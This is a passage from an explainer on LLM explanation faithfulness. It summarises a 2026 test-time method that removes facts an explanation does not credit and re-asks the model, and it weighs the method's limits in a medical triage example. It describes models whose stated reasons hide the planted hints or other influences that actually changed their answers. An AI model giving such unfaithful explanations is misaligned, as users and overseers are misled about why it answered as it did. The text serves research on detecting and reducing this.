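A system can change the answer to fit the explanation, instead of correcting the explanation to fit the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without training. The model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model lists the facts in the question, deletes those that aren't given as reasons in the explanation, and sends the shortened question to the first model in a new conversation. The user receives only the new answer and explanation.

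The researchers tested this on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. As in *Walk the Talk?*, they measured the correlation between measured and stated influences. The method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Instructing the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it to only 0.48 and 0.57. The method also necessarily scores a perfect 1 on a measure of how often explanations acknowledge the use of a hint, because it deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't acknowledge.

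The results were weaker on questions designed to elicit social stereotypes. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but only from 0.780 to 0.786 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the intervals overlapped for all three models. Qwen3.5-9B credited different facts each time it answered the same question, so the method deleted different things on each run and introduced about as many new hidden influences as it removed. The method also does nothing about facts that an explanation credits but the answer didn't need.

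For Model B, the method would delete the age, the fever and the taxi, leaving the two quoted phrases. We already know from the sufficiency test that this gives "urgent" a probability of 0.28, so the new answer would probably be "not urgent", even though the patient is 78 and has chest pain that spreads to the left arm. Luo and colleagues have in mind facts that shouldn't count, such as a job applicant's gender, where a changed answer is an improvement. A patient's age is medically relevant, so here it would be safer to show a doctor both answers than to return only the new one.

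The deleted facts can still affect the final answer, because the first response, written when the prompt included the patient's age, determines which facts are kept. If Model B cites the chest pain when the patient is 78 and the taxi when the patient is 38, the final answer will depend on the age even though the last prompt doesn't contain it.
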